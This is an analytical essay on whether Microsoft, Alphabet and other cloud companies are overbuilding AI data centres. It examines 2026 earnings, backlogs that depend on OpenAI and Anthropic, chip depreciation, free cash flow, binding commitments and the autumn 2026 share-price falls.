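On 20 January 2026, Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, brought up talk of an AI bubble with Nadella on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Nadella replied that for AI not to be a bubble, its benefits had to be "much more evenly spread", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). He said a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be people talking only about technology firms. He imagined them talking instead about a successful new drug that had reached patients because AI sped up its clinical trial.

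Journalists disagreed about what Nadella meant. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) treated his answer as a warning, while heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* reported that he saw no bubble. The transcript supports a reading between the two. He set a condition and said he was confident that AI would meet it, because the benefits were already spreading. But he said that, for the moment, the growth visible in developed countries came more from the capital spending itself.

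Other evidence from that week was discouraging. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*, cited a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which only 10% to 12% of companies reported benefits from AI in revenue or costs, and 56% reported none. Nadella's explanation was that companies have to reorganise their work around AI before it makes them more productive, and that large ones find this hardest. He may well be right, but if so, much of the demand could come too late for servers bought in 2026.

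Nadella had set a stricter test in February 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. His Davos test has no number, so almost any success outside the technology industry could count towards meeting it.

A more serious weakness is that Nadella's test, though a reasonable way to tell whether AI is useful, is a poor way to tell whether Microsoft has built too much. AI could pass it while the companies that built the data centres lost money, like the railway builders in Zuckerberg's example. Falling prices are one of the main ways in which benefits spread, but they also mean that the owners of the machines earn less for what they sell. Nadella said at Davos that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, halves about every three months. At that rate it falls to a sixteenth in a year, and a seller needs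 to sell sixteen times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Newer chips and better software can help to produce that many, but customers also have to want them.

### Turning customers away

Nadella was still describing a shortage after Microsoft's 2026 Build developer conference. In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery asked him whether there was a case that Microsoft had underinvested. "Not really," Nadella said, explaining that he did not want a few AI laboratories to take most of the company's compute. Microsoft was refusing to rent bare GPUs to many newer laboratories, a business he called "easy money".

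Microsoft refused the business partly because it lacked capacity. Nadella also told Thompson that he wished he could bring more of these laboratories onto Azure but that "we just cannot", because Microsoft was "supply-constrained". With more capacity it would have taken at least some of the business, so in the short run it had built too little.

Whether Microsoft should have built more depends on how long those customers would have stayed. Nadella expected OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres over time, though he thought they would also keep using other companies' clouds. A laboratory might rent every available GPU in 2026, then move half its work to its own data centres in 2029. Unless the contract ran longer, Microsoft would then need new customers for servers with about three years of their six-year life left.

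## Where the arguments conflict, and what the 2026 results show

### Does a shortage now rule out a glut later?

All three executives can point to more demand than their companies can meet, and the results for the third quarter of 2026 support them. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its growth had already risen from 63% in the first quarter to the 82% that Pichai (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google Cloud's operating margin also widened over the year, from about 24% to 36%, whereas cutting prices to fill surplus machines would normally shrink it.

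Some of that growth came from selling hardware rather than renting out capacity. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and said these sales contributed meaningfully to the quarter's growth, Rijo reported. A sale brings in revenue once and passes the risk of idle machines to the buyer, so it is weaker evidence of demand for Alphabet's own data centres than a rental is.

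Azure's revenue grew 48%, up from the 39% that Microsoft reported in January. Alphabet and Microsoft also have much larger backlogs of signed contracts. In the autumn of 2025, Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion and Microsoft's was $392 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). A year later, Alphabet's was $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*) and Microsoft's was $677 billion.

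Much of this money is due from two AI developers. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report by The Information quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* (2026). Evans dismissed talk of a bubble in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (2026), arguing that each of the four has a "broad and diverse customer set".

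Microsoft's figures give Evans some support. At the start of 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion. The remaining $344 billion, from other customers, was more than Microsoft's entire backlog of $298 billion a year earlier (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

But a cloud business with many customers can still depend on a few of them for its AI revenue. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, or 11% of its revenue. OpenAI had brought in $24.1 billion over the previous fiscal year, an average of $6 billion a quarter. Microsoft's total quarterly revenue grew by about $14.7 billion from a year earlier. Unless OpenAI's payments were above that average in the same quarter of 2025, it supplied more than 25% of the growth. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business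 still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, described an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. If OpenAI gives up thousands of AI chips, companies that use Azure to store files and run ordinary software will not necessarily take them over.

Alphabet depends more on Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion under a contract that runs to July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. Anthropic has also arranged to take more TPU capacity from 2028, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. If Alphabet includes that in its backlog, Anthropic's share is between 43% and 48%, which would fit The Information's estimate in the spring of more than 40%.

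### If the AI developers cannot pay

Anthropic can cover its payments for now. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $70 billion in payments was due over the following twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second quarter.

The later payments are harder to meet. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. To keep to that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its current pace. Revenue would reach that level within three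 quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but Anthropic has told investors to expect slower growth.

Anthropic's own customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Google's guaranteed income from Anthropic therefore depends on sales that Anthropic's customers have not committed to.

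If Anthropic failed and Google found new tenants at half the price, Google would lose roughly $8 billion a year of the minimum payments, which average about $16.5 billion. That loss would be nearly a fifth of Google Cloud's current operating income. Alphabet could survive it, although the additional TPU capacity would more than double the sum at risk. Half price may also be optimistic, because the most likely reason for Anthropic to fail would be that customers were buying less AI than it had expected, and then other AI developers would be giving up machines too.

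*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and that Google may provide up to $20 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet could therefore lose a customer, its investment and money it had lent.

OpenAI shows no obvious sign of struggling to pay Microsoft. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. If Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is $10 billion a quarter, that debt equals about 66 days of revenue, which is not unusual for a large business customer.

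A shortage can also weaken a backlog. Anthropic has the right to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, Sean reported, and some of the GPU capacity Microsoft rents from other companies is already late. If late buildings open after the shortage eases, customers with this right can look for a lower price elsewhere.

AI developers may stop renting from these companies even if they prosper. Anthropic has begun to lease its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Nadella expected the largest AI developers to do this. The 2026 results are good evidence that the machines now running have paying customers. But for capacity that opens in 2029, the companies are relying heavily on AI developers that will have to grow several times over and still want to rent from them.

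### How fast the investment loses value

Pichai's point about long useful lives fits buildings and power connections, while Nadella's fear of being stuck with one generation of chips fits the machines inside them. The yearly depreciation on $100 billion differs enormously between the two:

| What the $100 billion buys | Assumed useful life | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3 years | $33.3 billion |
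| Chips | 5 years | $20.0 billion |
| Chips | 6 years | $16.7 billion |
| Buildings | 15 years | $6.7 billion |
| Buildings | 25 years | $4.0 billion |

Managers choose the useful lives of their equipment, within limits that auditors accept, and have mostly lengthened them. Microsoft extended the life of its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Meta extended the life of certain servers and network equipment to five and a half years in January 2025, and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. But in 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, because AI was making technology change faster.

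In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. He argued that they were depreciating their equipment over too many years while Nvidia brought out new chips every two or three years, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia told analysts that its customers depreciated chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable to run. Nvidia has an interest in giving that answer, since customers will pay more for a chip that they expect to use for six years.

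An old chip can stay useful because a company can move it from training the largest models to running smaller ones. But its earnings depend on what customers could rent instead, and in a shortage they may have no alternative. Six-year-old chips that are busy in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what today's chips will earn in 2031 if compute is plentiful by then.

The companies also spread the cost of chips evenly over the years, which may not match when the chips bring in income. Suppose a chip brings in $100 in its first year and 30% less in each year after that. It would bring in $277 over five years, including $170 in the first two. If it spends its first year in a warehouse, as some of Microsoft's chips did, and newer chips still replace it at the end of the fifth year, it loses a fifth of its working life but 36% of its income. For $100 billion of chips, spreading the cost evenly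 would assign $20 billion to that idle year, which is too low if rents are falling.

Even that $20 billion would not appear in the year's profits, because depreciation normally starts only when a company puts an asset into service. Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2026, up from $78.6 billion nine months earlier (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Most were buildings and servers it was still constructing or installing. If half the value is servers with six-year lives and half is buildings with 25-year lives, these assets will add about $15 billion a year to Alphabet's depreciation, now about $33 billion, once they are all in service. If the servers last only three years, the increase will be $27 billion.

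Burry's criticism is about reported profit. Assuming a longer chip life in the accounts doesn't change how much cash a company has already spent, but how long the chips actually last determines how much it must spend next. Keeping a $100 billion fleet at the same size means replacing about $17 billion of it a year if chips last six years, and $33 billion if they last three. If Nadella is right about the speed of change, Pichai's plan to work through a surplus slowly would be expensive, because the chips would lose most of their value while Alphabet waited.

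### Can the companies absorb a mistake?

Zuckerberg said Meta could slow its building and survive, and Pichai thought Alphabet could find other uses for its spare machines. Given the companies' profits, it is reasonable to expect both to survive. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, so if $100 billion of equipment became worthless, the loss would equal about seven and a half months of operating income.

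Critics are more worried about cash flow. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the quarter and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's was positive, although that figure excludes equipment acquired through finance leases. Microsoft also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, while Alphabet repurchased no shares.

Building was not the only cause of Alphabet's negative free cash flow. Changes in working capital, such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and growing inventory, used up $17.4 billion of cash. Without these changes, free cash flow would have been about $8.3 billion. Over the previous twelve months it was still positive, at $19.7 billion, though 73% lower than a year earlier.

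Alphabet's free cash flow will probably be worse next quarter. To meet its 2026 guidance, the company has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in $42.3 billion again, free cash flow will fall to roughly minus $21 billion to minus $31 billion. Alphabet raised money ahead of this, selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion equity raise, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Meta has also borrowed heavily.

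Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quoted, called this a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a "nobody wants it" problem. That is a fair description of the third quarter. But a company that pays with borrowed money has less room to misjudge demand, because it must still pay its lenders when its machines are idle.

### Why slowing down takes time

The claim that a company can slow its building is also weaker if it has already signed for what it plans to build. Rijo reported that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. The largest item in its filing is $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. Another $130.5 billion is for leases that have not started, mostly for data centres and energy infrastructure. Alphabet's purchase commitments and other contractual obligations had stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase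 commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*.

Alphabet's commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as servers, and it will pay them over many years. It may also be able to sell some of what it doesn't need. Google and Meta took over sites that Microsoft gave up in 2025, but they did so because they still wanted more capacity, and companies might not want more in a glut.

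Suppose a company plans to spend $200 billion in each of the next two years, and has signed binding orders for 70% of the first year's spending and 40% of the second's. If its managers see demand weakening and stop ordering today, they can still avoid $180 billion of the planned spending, but they have to spend the other $220 billion, which is more than half of the total.

Alphabet has also promised to pay the rent on other companies' data centres if the tenants stop paying. By the end of September it had signed $48.0 billion of these agreements, which it calls backstops, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, Sean reported. Lenders charge the developers less because they are relying on Alphabet's credit. After a default, Alphabet can use the building itself, find another tenant or, in some cases, pay to end the agreement.

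The backstops cost Alphabet little in a shortage, because another tenant soon takes any vacant data centre. In a glut they could be expensive, because Alphabet would have to pay for extra capacity when it already had too much of its own. Part of its spending would then rise as demand fell, even if Pichai had stopped every new project.

Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, its joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet has also promised $10.0 billion of future backstops for Crux AI. If the venture could not pay its bills, Alphabet could both lose the revenue and have to cover rent.

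Alphabet's commitments show that a company can't wait for clear signs of a glut and then expect its spending to stop, though a slowdown is still possible.

### The share-price falls of autumn 2026

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, when it published its results. Investors disliked the negative free cash flow, but they also disliked the slower-than-expected growth in search revenue, which had little to do with data centres. Search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that Google Cloud had done its job and that the problem was "everything else".

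Two days later the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Investors were also uneasy about free cash flow, which was negative in the third quarter at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX.

Share prices can fall even when nobody has changed their forecast of demand. If investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and want a 5% return, they will pay $200 a share. If they become more nervous and want 5.5%, they will pay only $182, a drop of 9%, even though the company's machines, customers and expected earnings are the same. For the same reason, a high share price is not evidence that a company has built the right amount.

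Falling share prices can still change how much the companies build. Alphabet now pays for part of its building programme by selling shares, and after an 11% fall in the price it has to sell about 12% more shares to raise the same sum. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, which gives them a reason to press for less spending even while Google Cloud is short of capacity.
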